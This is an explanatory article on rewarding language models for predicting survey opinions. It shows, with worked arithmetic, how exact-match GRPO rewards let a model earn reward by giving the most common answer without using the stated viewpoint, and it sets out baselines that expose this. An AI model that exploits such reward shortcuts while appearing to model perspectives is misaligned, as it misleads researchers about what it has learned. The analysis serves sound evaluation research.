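# Base-rate shortcuts and perspective modeling in rewards for predicting opinions and values

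## Training models to predict what people think

Researchers train large language models to predict how a person, or the members of a group, would answer a question about opinions or values. Social scientists want such models to test a survey before paying to run it with real respondents. Developers want assistants that can answer from a viewpoint other than the default. A common method rewards the model when its predicted answer matches the recorded one. The model can earn this reward by using what it has learned about the viewpoint, but it can also earn much of it just by learning which answers are common.

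A survey question from the American polling organization Pew illustrates both routes. It asks whether the government should provide more assistance to people in need, should provide less, or is providing about the right amount. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave language models this question along with a one-word description of the person answering. The correct answer was "more" for "Liberal" and "less" for "Conservative". One of their trained models got both right, each time after writing a paragraph of suitable reasons.

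For the liberal, though, a model needs no reasons at all. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Government’s Role*, 41% of American adults said "more" in 2024, 27% said "less" and 30% chose the middle answer. "More" is therefore the best single guess about an American of unknown politics, and a model that ignores the word "Liberal" gets the same reward as one that uses it. The conservative's version separates the two models. Among Republicans 46% said "less" and only 21% said "more", so the all-purpose guess fails. (Pew's figures are by party, not ideology, and they are more recent than the polls behind the training data, so they only illustrate the pattern.)

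A question's *base rates* are the shares of all respondents who give each answer. The *majority answer* is the most common one, even if fewer than half of respondents give it, as here. A model takes a *base-rate shortcut* when it earns reward by giving common answers without using the stated viewpoint.

### Three things to predict

Studies differ in what they count as the correct answer, and a good result on one target says little about another.

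Zhang and colleagues used the group's most common answer as the target, which gives each pair of question and group one right answer and leaves out dissenters. In Pew's 2024 figures, 60% of Democrats said "more", so the target for "Democrat" would be "more", and the other 40% would not appear in the data.

A model can also be trained to predict the answer that one real respondent gave, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*. Their prompt describes the respondent by up to twelve attributes, including age, education, religion, party, income and ideology. Two people can share all twelve and still disagree, so no model can get a perfect score.

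The remaining target is the group's full distribution: 60% "more", 10% "less" and 30% "about right" for Democrats. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, scored models on this with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$TV(p,\hat p)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-\hat p_k|$$

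This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model puts all its probability on "more" for Democrats. It matches the majority target perfectly, but its distribution is 0.40 away from the real one. A model that ignores party and returns the figures for the whole public is only about 0.18 away, so it scores better on the distribution target.

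Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If every respondent answered "A great deal", a model that predicts "A fair amount" gets the same score as one that predicts "Not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the probability would have to move to match the responses.

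### Where the answers come from

Much of this work uses OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Because the polls record individual answers and demographic information, the dataset can supply all three targets. Zhang and colleagues turned the dataset into about 91,000 question-group pairs, while Ma and colleagues trained on about 169,000 individual answers from two of the polls.

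Santurkar and colleagues wrote that such questions have no "correct" answer, and they offered the dataset as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Rewarding a model for matching the recorded answers does optimize for the dataset. This isn't necessarily a misuse, but a "correct" prediction is then only one that agrees with the survey.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started from 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgments. Each situation comes with several values, rights or duties, and the task is to say whether a given one supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. For example, if the action is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. The labels do not come from a survey.

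People wrote the situations, and GPT-4 generated the values, labels and explanations. (Zhang and colleagues call the explanations human-written, which does not match the account of the people who made the dataset.) Annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three accepted the label in 87% of cases. The labels are therefore reasonable, but they come from GPT-4 rather than from respondents, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of what a value implies. The dataset has no human base rates to exploit, but a model can exploit the *label prior*, which is how often "supports", "opposes" and "either" are each correct across the whole dataset.

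Two cross-national surveys widen the range of viewpoints. The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981 and covers around a hundred countries, and the European Social Survey has polled people across Europe about every two years since 2002. Language-model researchers often use the World Values Survey through GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines its questions with questions from Pew's surveys abroad. GlobalOpinionQA gives answer distributions by country, so it suits the majority and distribution targets. Predicting individual respondents requires the original survey records.

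### How the training works

The simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers to make it more likely to produce those answers. Zhang and colleagues trained on answers alone and, separately, on answers preceded by a paragraph of reasoning.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own reasoning and answer instead of imitating a text, and a program checks the answer. The method suits problems with a definite solution, such as arithmetic, where the program compares the final number, and coding, where it runs the code against tests (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). For opinions, the program compares the chosen option with the recorded one. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This *exact-match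 reward* mathematically favors some predictions over others even when the model understands the group perfectly.

RLVR still needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the model. Both training studies used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and grades each against the rest. ("Group" here means a batch of responses and has nothing to do with groups of people.) In the form that *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives, a response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

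$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then makes the responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and Ma and colleagues sampled 8.

Two features of this rule matter for shortcuts. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so a paragraph about liberal principles gains credit whenever the answer after it is right, even if the paragraph had nothing to do with the answer. And if all the responses in a batch earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

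### Two aims

Researchers who train models this way usually have one of two aims, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined. A model has *steerable pluralism* if, given a question and an attribute such as a culture, a value or a political school, it produces an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. This is what someone needs who wants an assistant to write from a particular standpoint. A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does, which is what a simulated survey needs. (Their paper also defines Overton pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable answers at once. It concerns long replies more than predicted options.)

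Each aim has a known weakness. Steering toward an attribute that is too broad can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism depends on someone choosing the population, and a model can match a whole population well while being badly wrong about groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly, but it is off by 0.6 in total variation distance for each group.

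Predicting one respondent's answer fits neither aim neatly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism, since the model adapts to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because accuracy about individuals does not show that a model represents the disagreement among them. Their caution seems right for exact-match rewards, since a model that predicts "more" for every Democrat is correct for 60% of them but represents none of the others.

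### Shortcut learning

The worry about shortcuts is older than language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures that earlier researchers had studied under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach.

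Their example of a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays is closer to the base-rate shortcut. The system did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make decent predictions from how common pneumonia was there, with very little information about the patient's lungs.

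Ordinary testing does not catch this kind of shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it passed a test on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the shapes moved. To detect a shortcut, a test has to include cases where the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer. In opinion prediction, testing on new respondents to the same questions does not do this, because the common answers stay common.

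### What counts as modeling a perspective

A model can be said to do *perspective modeling* if its predictions change with information about the viewpoint in the way human answers do, including on questions that were not in its training data. This definition covers only what an observer can measure, not what happens inside the model. Giving eloquent reasons for a prediction is not enough to meet it.

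Nor is it enough for the predictions to change. Wu and Bodhwani put this as "movement is not fidelity", and they propose comparing the model's distance from the human group before and after it receives the group's name:

$$\text{gain}=d(h,m)-d(h,m')$$

Here $h$ is the human group's distribution, $m$ is the model's distribution without a viewpoint, $m'$ is its distribution when told to answer as the group, and $d$ is a distance such as total variation. A positive result means the viewpoint brought the model closer to the group. Suppose the model's default answers to the assistance question match the whole public's, which are about 0.18 from the Democrats'. When told to answer as a Democrat, it shifts to 70% "more", 5% "less" and 25% "about right". The distance falls to 0.10, so the gain is +0.08. If it shifts to 100% "more" instead, it moves in the right direction but exaggerates the group's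 view, so the distance grows to 0.40 and the gain is −0.22.

Predictions draw on the viewpoint to different degrees. At the lowest level, the prediction depends only on the question, so every respondent gets the same one. At the next level, it also depends on the respondent's group, which may be as broad as "Liberal" or as narrow as one defined by Ma and colleagues' twelve attributes. Even the narrow version is prediction by group, because everyone who fits the description gets the same prediction. At the highest level, the prediction uses information about the individual, such as their answers to earlier questions.

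Many people's values differ from those typical of their party. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted 10,357 American adults by their answers to 30 questions about values, without considering their party affiliation. About 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican landed in groups to the left of center, and a similar share of Democrats landed to the right.

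A forecaster of opinions should still start from what most people say, just as a doctor should consider how common pneumonia is at a hospital before looking at the scan. Suppose a model has to predict individual answers to the assistance question from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. By Pew's figures, always predicting "more" would be right about 40% of the time, while predicting "more" for Democrats and "less" for Republicans would be right 53% of the time. The party label adds roughly 12 points to the accuracy the model could get without it.

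On some questions, knowing a person's party doesn't help a model that must pick one answer. Pew Research Center found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans want no reduction of any kind in Social Security benefits. The best guess is therefore the same for both parties. A model that gave the opposite answer for Republicans, because it sounds more Republican, would be wrong for about three-quarters of them.

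## What an exact-match reward pays for

### Why the most common answer wins

Imagine asking one question of everyone who fits the same prompt, such as everyone a dataset describes only as "Democrat". Let $p(k)$ be the share of them who give answer $k$. A model that answers $k$ matches those people and misses the rest, so its average reward is $p(k)$. A model can also vary its answer, giving answer $k$ with probability $\pi(k)$. Its average reward is then

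$$\sum_k \pi(k)\,p(k)$$

The expected reward is a weighted average of the shares of people who give each answer, so it can't exceed the largest share. The best policy (the model's rule for choosing answers) is therefore to give the most common answer every time. Another policy can do equally well only if two or more answers tie for most common.

In Pew's assistance question, 60% of Democrats said "more", 30% "about right" and 10% "less". A model that always predicts "more" for Democrats scores 0.60. A model that draws its predictions at random from the true distribution predicts "more" 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, which contributes 0.36 to its score. The other two answers contribute 0.09 and 0.01, for a total of 0.46. The second model scores 14 points lower even though its predictions match the distribution of Democrats' answers.

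No compromise between the two is optimal. Moving one percentage point of probability from "about right" to "more" raises the average reward by 0.003, whether the model currently says "more" 60% of the time or 98% of the time, so nothing in the reward stops the shift at the human share. The size of the lead makes no difference to the optimum either. If people split 40/35/25, the best policy is still to give the 40% answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the cause of this kind of collapse in the goal of maximizing expected reward, not in any particular algorithm. (Rewards that score stated probabilities, or that pay less for common answers, have different optima.)

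Accuracy can therefore rise without the model learning anything about people. A model that first samples answers 60/30/10 and later always answers "more" gains 14 percentage points, although its samples already matched the distribution. Such gains can appear whenever researchers score sampled answers, as Ma and colleagues did.

The same arithmetic affects how to read their baseline. A predictor that drew every respondent's answer from the question's base rates was right 46.4% of the time, and the model they trained with an exact-match reward reached 51.6%. That looks like evidence that the model used the respondents' descriptions, but drawing from the base rates isn't the best a model can do without them. For any distribution, the share of the majority answer lies between $\sum_k p(k)^2$ and the square root of that sum. A predictor that gave each question's majority answer would thus have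 scored somewhere between about 46% and 68% on the same data, and 51.6% falls inside that range. (Ma and colleagues also measured group differences directly, with a separate statistic.)

### One GRPO update, step by step

GRPO makes many small updates, which may or may not reach this optimum. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm to train a model without needing a second one to estimate how well the first usually does.

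Suppose that in eight responses to the "Democrat" prompt, the model outputs "more" five times, "about right" twice and "less" once. The program compares each response with the respondent's one recorded answer. If that answer is "more", the rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625. Centering (subtracting the mean) turns them into +0.375 and −0.625. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives advantages of +0.77 for each "more" and −1.29 for each of the others.

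Another Democrat may have given a different answer to the same prompt. This table shows the reward the same eight samples would get for each possible recorded answer.

| Recorded answer | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if the sample matches | Advantage if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| About right | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Less | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

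Rare matches get the largest advantages. *SPPO* (2026) derives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ for a correct sample when the success rate is $s$, and this grows as $s$ shrinks. The lone "less" sample therefore gets a large positive advantage whenever the respondent also said "less", but only one Democrat in ten did. Over ten Democrats in the survey's proportions, the advantages add up to about +2.5 for each "more" sample, −2.9 for each "about right" and −6.8 for the "less". The model becomes more likely to say "more", which it already says slightly more often than Democrats do.

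Centering, which means subtracting the batch mean from each reward, doesn't contribute to this. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that centering leaves the direction of the average update unchanged as long as each response's reward depends on that response alone. The proof doesn't cover rewards that compare a response with the rest of its batch. They also found that, with two samples per prompt, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer even when the reward was for matching a country's whole distribution.

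Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with very large batches, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective from the chance $s$ of a correct answer to $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$. They add that choosing between such objectives doesn't change the optimum if the model is flexible enough. Their argument assumes that each question has a fixed set of correct answers, but in opinion data the recorded answer to the same prompt can be "more" for one respondent and "less" for another.

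When the arcsine objective is averaged over respondents, the best policy for the 60/30/10 split, and for every yes/no question, is still to give the majority answer every time. For the 40/35/25 split, it is to answer in proportions of roughly 73/18/8, which is less extreme than 100/0/0 but still far from the human shares. With batches of only eight, Davis and Recht's finite-batch formula again makes the 40% answer the best choice every time. So the division can reduce the collapse on close questions but doesn't eliminate it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident when they state probabilities instead of picking options, and *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that it can also flatten those probabilities or shift them between answers.

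As the model settles on one answer, batches with equal rewards become common, and these teach it nothing. If each of $G$ samples has a chance $s$ of being right, the probability of such a batch is $s^G+(1-s)^G$, which *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) uses to decide which prompts are worth sampling. With $G=8$, once the model says "more" 95% of the time, all eight samples say "more" in 66% of batches. The rewards are then equal whether the respondent said "more" (eight 1s) or "less" (eight 0s). The answer of a respondent who said "less" can shift the model away from "more" only if at least one sample also says "less", and few samples do by this stage. Some researchers drop these prompts from the update, as Chen, He and Zhao (2026) did when training models on mathematics in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*.

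Researchers who train models without labels use the term "majority-vote reward" for a different method, which Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) describe in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the most frequent answer among the model's own samples in the batch, and recorded answers are not used. In the batch above, "more" would be the most frequent answer, so both methods favor it. But if the model had said "about right" five times, the majority-vote reward would favor "about right", which only 30% of Democrats choose, while the exact-match reward would still favor "more" on average.

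*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that majority-vote training can push a model toward giving the same answer to every input. The method often works in mathematics anyway because, as Wilson and colleagues found, the wrong votes on different problems have little in common and largely cancel out. They expect it to fail where many prompts share the same error. A model with a consistent political lean would probably make the same error across many opinion questions.

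### What a penalty for leaving the starting model does

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Without division by the standard deviation, the objective for a prompt is

$$\sum_k \pi(k)\,p(k)-\beta\sum_k \pi(k)\log\frac{\pi(k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)}$$

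where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's distribution. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives $\log\pi(k)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)+p(k)/\beta+\text{constant}$. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi(k)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\,\exp\!\big(p(k)/\beta\big)$$

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to earlier work in control theory.

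The next table starts from a model that already matches the Democrats' 60/30/10 exactly.

| β | "More" | "About right" | "Less" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 0.04 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0.60 |

A strong penalty preserves the human distribution here only because the model started with it. If the starting model instead gives "more" 20% of the time, "about right" 60% and "less" 20%, then $\beta=1$ leaves it at 26/58/16, close to its mistaken starting distribution, and $\beta=0.1$ takes it to about 87% "more". No value of $\beta$ brings it to the human distribution of 60/30/10.

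The coefficients in use are small. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02, and Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, set it at 0.04. By the formula, neither value preserves much of the spread in answers when the majority answer leads by 30 points. More of the spread remains on closer questions. For example, with $\beta=0.04$, a model that starts at 40/35/25 ends at about 79/20/1.

GRPO as usually implemented doesn't follow this formula exactly, because its way of estimating the penalty leads to a different resting point. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) works this out for questions with two answers and two samples per prompt. Applied to exact-match rewards on a yes/no question that people answer 60/40, training stops where

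$$p(\text{yes})-p(\text{no})=\beta\,\frac{\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

with $\pi$ as the model's probability of "yes". From a starting model that matches the 60/40 split, and with $\beta=0.02$, the model would end up saying "yes" 96% of the time. The exponential formula gives more than 99.99%. The penalty is therefore more effective in practice than the table suggests, but 96% is still a long way from 60%.

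One of Ziaei's experiments comes close to testing the derivation. The reward for each sampled answer was the share of people in the respondent's country who gave that answer, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. This is the average exact-match reward on a different scale, so the same answer is best, but it removes the noise from comparing with individual respondents. On six questions not used in training, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while the spread of the model's answers within countries fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%.

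A second run, which rewarded matches with individual respondents and gave smaller penalties to nearer misses, ended at 38.6%, almost where it began. Ziaei attributes this to the randomness of individual answers, which gives training no stable direction. That is plausible, but the run also used batches one-eighth the size, so the runs differed in more than their rewards. Whatever the cause, a reward's theoretical optimum does not show whether training will reach it.

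### How much the viewpoint is worth

So far everyone has shared the same prompt. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question, and 80% of the first group and 40% of the second say "yes". Overall, 60% say "yes", so a model that ignores the group and always says "yes" scores 0.60. A model that says "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second is right for 80% of the first and 60% of the second, so it scores 0.70. Taking the group's viewpoint into account therefore adds only 0.10 to the score.

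A third model represents both groups' distributions perfectly and samples its answers from them. It scores 0.68 on the first group and 0.52 on the second, for an average of 0.60, the same as the model that ignores the group. We therefore can't distinguish a model that fully captures how the groups differ from one that ignores the difference by exact-match score alone.

When the groups share a majority answer, as Democrats and Republicans do on Social Security benefits, using the viewpoint doesn't raise the score, even if the groups are far apart. If 80% of one group and 55% of an equally large group say "yes", the score is 0.675 with or without the group's name. Small groups also have little effect on the score. On a yes/no question, using the viewpoint raises the score by the dissenting group's share of the data multiplied by the margin of its majority. In the first example that was 0.5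 × 0.2 = 0.10, but it would be 0.02 if the dissenting group made up a tenth of the respondents.

These figures assume that the target is one person's answer. Zhang and colleagues used each group's most common answer instead, so $p(k)$ for a model that ignores the group is a share of groups, not of people. This widens the gap between using and ignoring the group when the groups' most common answers differ. In the 80/40 example the targets are "yes" and "no", so ignoring the group scores 0.50 and using it scores 1.00. When all the groups have the same majority answer, however narrow the majority, a model that ignores the group also scores 1.00. If "more" is the most common answer in nine groups out of ten, always answering "more" scores 0.90, even if barely half the people in each of those nine groups chose it.

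### Dividing up the attainable accuracy

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. A model can start by giving the same answer to everything, then use the question, then also the group, and finally the individual. At each step it makes the best single guess it can with the information it has. Extra information can't make that guess worse, so the attainable accuracy either rises or stays the same.

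The worked example adds a second yes/no question, to which 20% of the first group and 40% of the second say "yes". It also assumes that respondents' earlier answers would let the best possible predictor be right 80% of the time. The last column gives figures that Ziaei calculated from 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey, with countries as the groups.

| Information used | Best rule | Two-question example | World Values Survey |
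|---|---|---|---|
| Label prior | Say "no" every time | 0.55 | – |
| Question | Give the question's majority answer | 0.65 | 0.526 |
| Group | Give the group's majority answer | 0.70 | 0.632 |
| Individual | Give the person's most likely answer | 0.80 | – |

In the example, a model can score 0.65, 10 points above the label prior, without using any viewpoint. Information about the group adds 5 points, all from the first question, since both groups mostly say "no" to the second. Information about the individual adds 10 more. On real data, the highest achievable score is below 1 because people don't always repeat their own answers. Ziaei cites an interview study in which models of individual participants reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

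In the World Values Survey data, knowing the country as well as the question raises the achievable score by about 11 points. This figure is slightly too high because Ziaei found each country's majority answer from the same responses used for scoring. The gain from more detail about the respondent varies by question. The prompts also place each person in one of three tiers by how strongly they hold what the survey's researchers call self-expression values. Giving the majority answer for each country and tier, instead of for each country, added 7.0 points on whether men make better political leaders than women, 1.7 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and 0.1 on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The gains on the first two questions are partly circular because the survey partly computes the tiers from answers to those questions.

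These layers measure the score attainable with each kind of information, but a model can reach the same score in another way. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no training on the survey, scored 52.8%, almost exactly the score from giving every respondent each question's majority answer. Yet GPT-4o varied its answers from one respondent to the next. Within a country, its answers had 58% of the human spread, whereas majority answers would have none.

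## Baselines and data splits that expose a base-rate shortcut

A score such as GPT-4o's 52.8% is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers compare it with the scores of simpler predictors that lack some of the information. They also test the model on data where the suspected shortcut should fail.

### From random guessing to a regression

The baselines run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a model shows by beating it |
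|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The number of options | It does better than chance |
| Most common label overall | The label prior | It does more than favor one label or letter |
| Blind marginal | The question's base rates, sampled at random | On accuracy, very little; on distributions, that it does more than copy the whole public |
| Question-majority baseline | The question's majority answer | Its answers depend on something about the respondent |
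| Same model without a persona | The question and the model's general knowledge | The stated viewpoint improves its predictions |
| Model trained on only the question or only the viewpoint | Half of the input | It gains from combining the two |
| Group lookup or regression on demographics | How people with similar descriptions answered | It knows more than a table of group answers |

The question-majority baseline is the most direct check for a base-rate shortcut. If it uses the base rates of the test data, no predictor that ignores the respondent can be more accurate. The blind marginal is easier to beat, because a model can do so by always giving the most common answer. A model that clearly beats the question-majority baseline must be using information about the respondent. Falling short of it doesn't prove that a model ignores the respondent, since the model may be using that information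 badly.

Removing the persona shows whether it helps a particular model. But a model's default answers are not the public's base rates. If the defaults are far from those rates, almost any hint about who is answering may improve them, so a gain doesn't prove that the model knows much about the group.

A lookup table is a stronger baseline. The one in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and falls back on broader groups when it has too few matches. The paper also fits a logistic regression and a random forest to the same information. All three learned from half of the respondents, and the test used people from the other half. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time and the regression 62.2%. The best of four language models,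 Claude Sonnet 4.6, only tied the lookup table. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table scored about 39%, and the language models scored between 17% and 28%.

These language models were not trained on the survey answers, whereas the lookup table was built from thousands of people's answers to the same questions. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the models, though it would be fair to a model trained with a reward on those answers. A model can also lose to the table by relying too much on a person's political views, so losing doesn't show that the models ignored demographics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

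A regression is a fair baseline only if it gets the same information as the model. Otherwise, a model that sees a person's earlier answers could beat a regression on demographics just because earlier answers are more informative. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, therefore gave both the regression and the language models the respondent's answers to eight other questions and, in some conditions, up to 15 demographic facts. Once the language models had the earlier answers, the demographic facts did little to improve their predictions for individuals. The regression was fitted separately for each question, so it works only for questions that people have already answered.

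### Leaving out half of the input

Training a model on only part of the input is a standard check in *natural language inference*, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to decide. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premise, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, its accuracy was 69.0%, against 34.3% for the most common label. It scored 86.6% on another dataset, which tests what a sentence implies about the people and things in it, such as whether someone was aware of an event. That was higher than the best result reported until then.

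SNLI is easy to exploit because the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses, one for each label after seeing a premise, fell into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which reports a similar experiment, gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A classifier can learn that "not" often signals a contradiction without using the premise. Poliak and colleagues took their inspiration from researchers who had picked the right endings for short stories without using the stories.

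For opinions, the viewpoint corresponds to the premise, so a question-only model leaves it out. Such a model can't beat the question-majority baseline on questions whose base rates are known. It is mainly useful for new questions, where it shows how well a model can guess the common answer from the wording alone.

In most surveys, a viewpoint-only model has fewer patterns to exploit, because option A means something different in each question. In the *Value Kaleidoscope* data, the labels are always "supports", "opposes" and "either". If the label for honesty is usually "opposes", a model could get many cases right without seeing the situation. GPT-4 generated the values and labels together and may have introduced patterns of its own, so the viewpoint-only test is worth running on this dataset.

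The two fields differ in what a high partial-input score means. Poliak and colleagues distinguish background knowledge about the world, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from accidental regularities in a dataset. Base rates of opinion are mostly knowledge about the world, so a strong question-only score isn't a flaw in a survey dataset. But it has to be subtracted from the model's score with the viewpoint included before the model is credited with using that viewpoint.

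Researchers in natural language inference also split their test sets into easy cases, which a hypothesis-only model gets right, and hard cases, which it gets wrong. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), the gap between a model's scores on the two shows how far it has overcome the bias. A similar split for opinions works better if it selects whole groups whose majority answer differs from the public's, such as Republicans on the assistance question, and keeps every member of those groups. If the test instead kept only respondents who disagreed with the question's majority, the only Democrats left would be the 40% who didn't say "more", and a model that predicts the answer most Democrats give would score zero on them.

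### Baselines for full distributions

Meister and colleagues compared models with baselines on the distribution target. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly. They also collected a dataset of book preferences by asking 346 people to rate how likely they were to read various titles. The groups were countries for GlobalOpinionQA and Democrats, Republicans, men and women for the other two datasets, with Black and white Americans added for OpinionQA.

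Models received the question alone, with an instruction to answer as the group (persona steering), or with that instruction and the group's real answers to five similar questions (few-shot steering). The best model, Anthropic's Opus, had a total variation distance of 0.226 from the human distributions, averaged over the three datasets and the two kinds of steering. GPT-4 was next at 0.229. A uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability, scored 0.363. A majority-vote baseline, which puts all the probability on the group's most common answer, scored 0.712 (0.707 in the text of the paper).

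The majority-vote baseline would be perfect on Zhang and colleagues' target, but here it does worse than the uniform baseline. Its distance from the group is the share of people who gave any other answer. For Democrats on the assistance question, that distance is 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the uniform baseline. The majority answer is still more accurate, at 60% compared with 33% for a random guess. When a question has two options, the majority answer is closer to the group than the uniform baseline only if more than 75% of the group chose it.

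The published majority-vote figures look too high for this definition. The book questions have four options, and the uniform baseline was 0.223 away from the actual ratings, so the most common rating averaged at most 47% of responses and the majority vote was off by at least 0.53. The paper reports 0.700, but an error that large would require ratings spread so evenly that the uniform baseline would have been closer than 0.223. The ranking is the same either way.

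Splitting the results by dataset shows that naming the group in a persona helped GPT-4 on OpinionQA but not on books. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's distance from the groups was 0.400 without a persona, slightly worse than the uniform baseline's 0.381, and 0.181 with one. On books, the persona increased GPT-4's distance from 0.230 to 0.248, and no model with a persona beat the uniform baseline. Few-shot steering brought Opus to 0.207. The models could apparently predict some political differences between Democrats and Republicans from the groups' names, but they needed examples to make useful predictions about the groups' taste in books.

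Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the distributions for OpinionQA and the books. The workers averaged 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The leaderboard has no baseline based on the whole public's answers, so it can't show how much of a model's score came from knowing what people in general think.

Later benchmarks use other questions, so their scores don't extend this leaderboard to newer models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets and built the uniform baseline into the score:

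$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's and $U$ is uniform. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution exactly and 0 if it does only as well as assigning equal probabilities to every answer. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the dataset's average distance between the human and uniform distributions, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first among 45 models with 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

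A model can still get a positive score without modeling a group's viewpoint. If it answers for Democrats with the figures for the whole public, its distance on the assistance question is 0.18, and it earns about 32 points. One part of SimBench covers only each dataset's whole population, so the base rates are the correct answers there.

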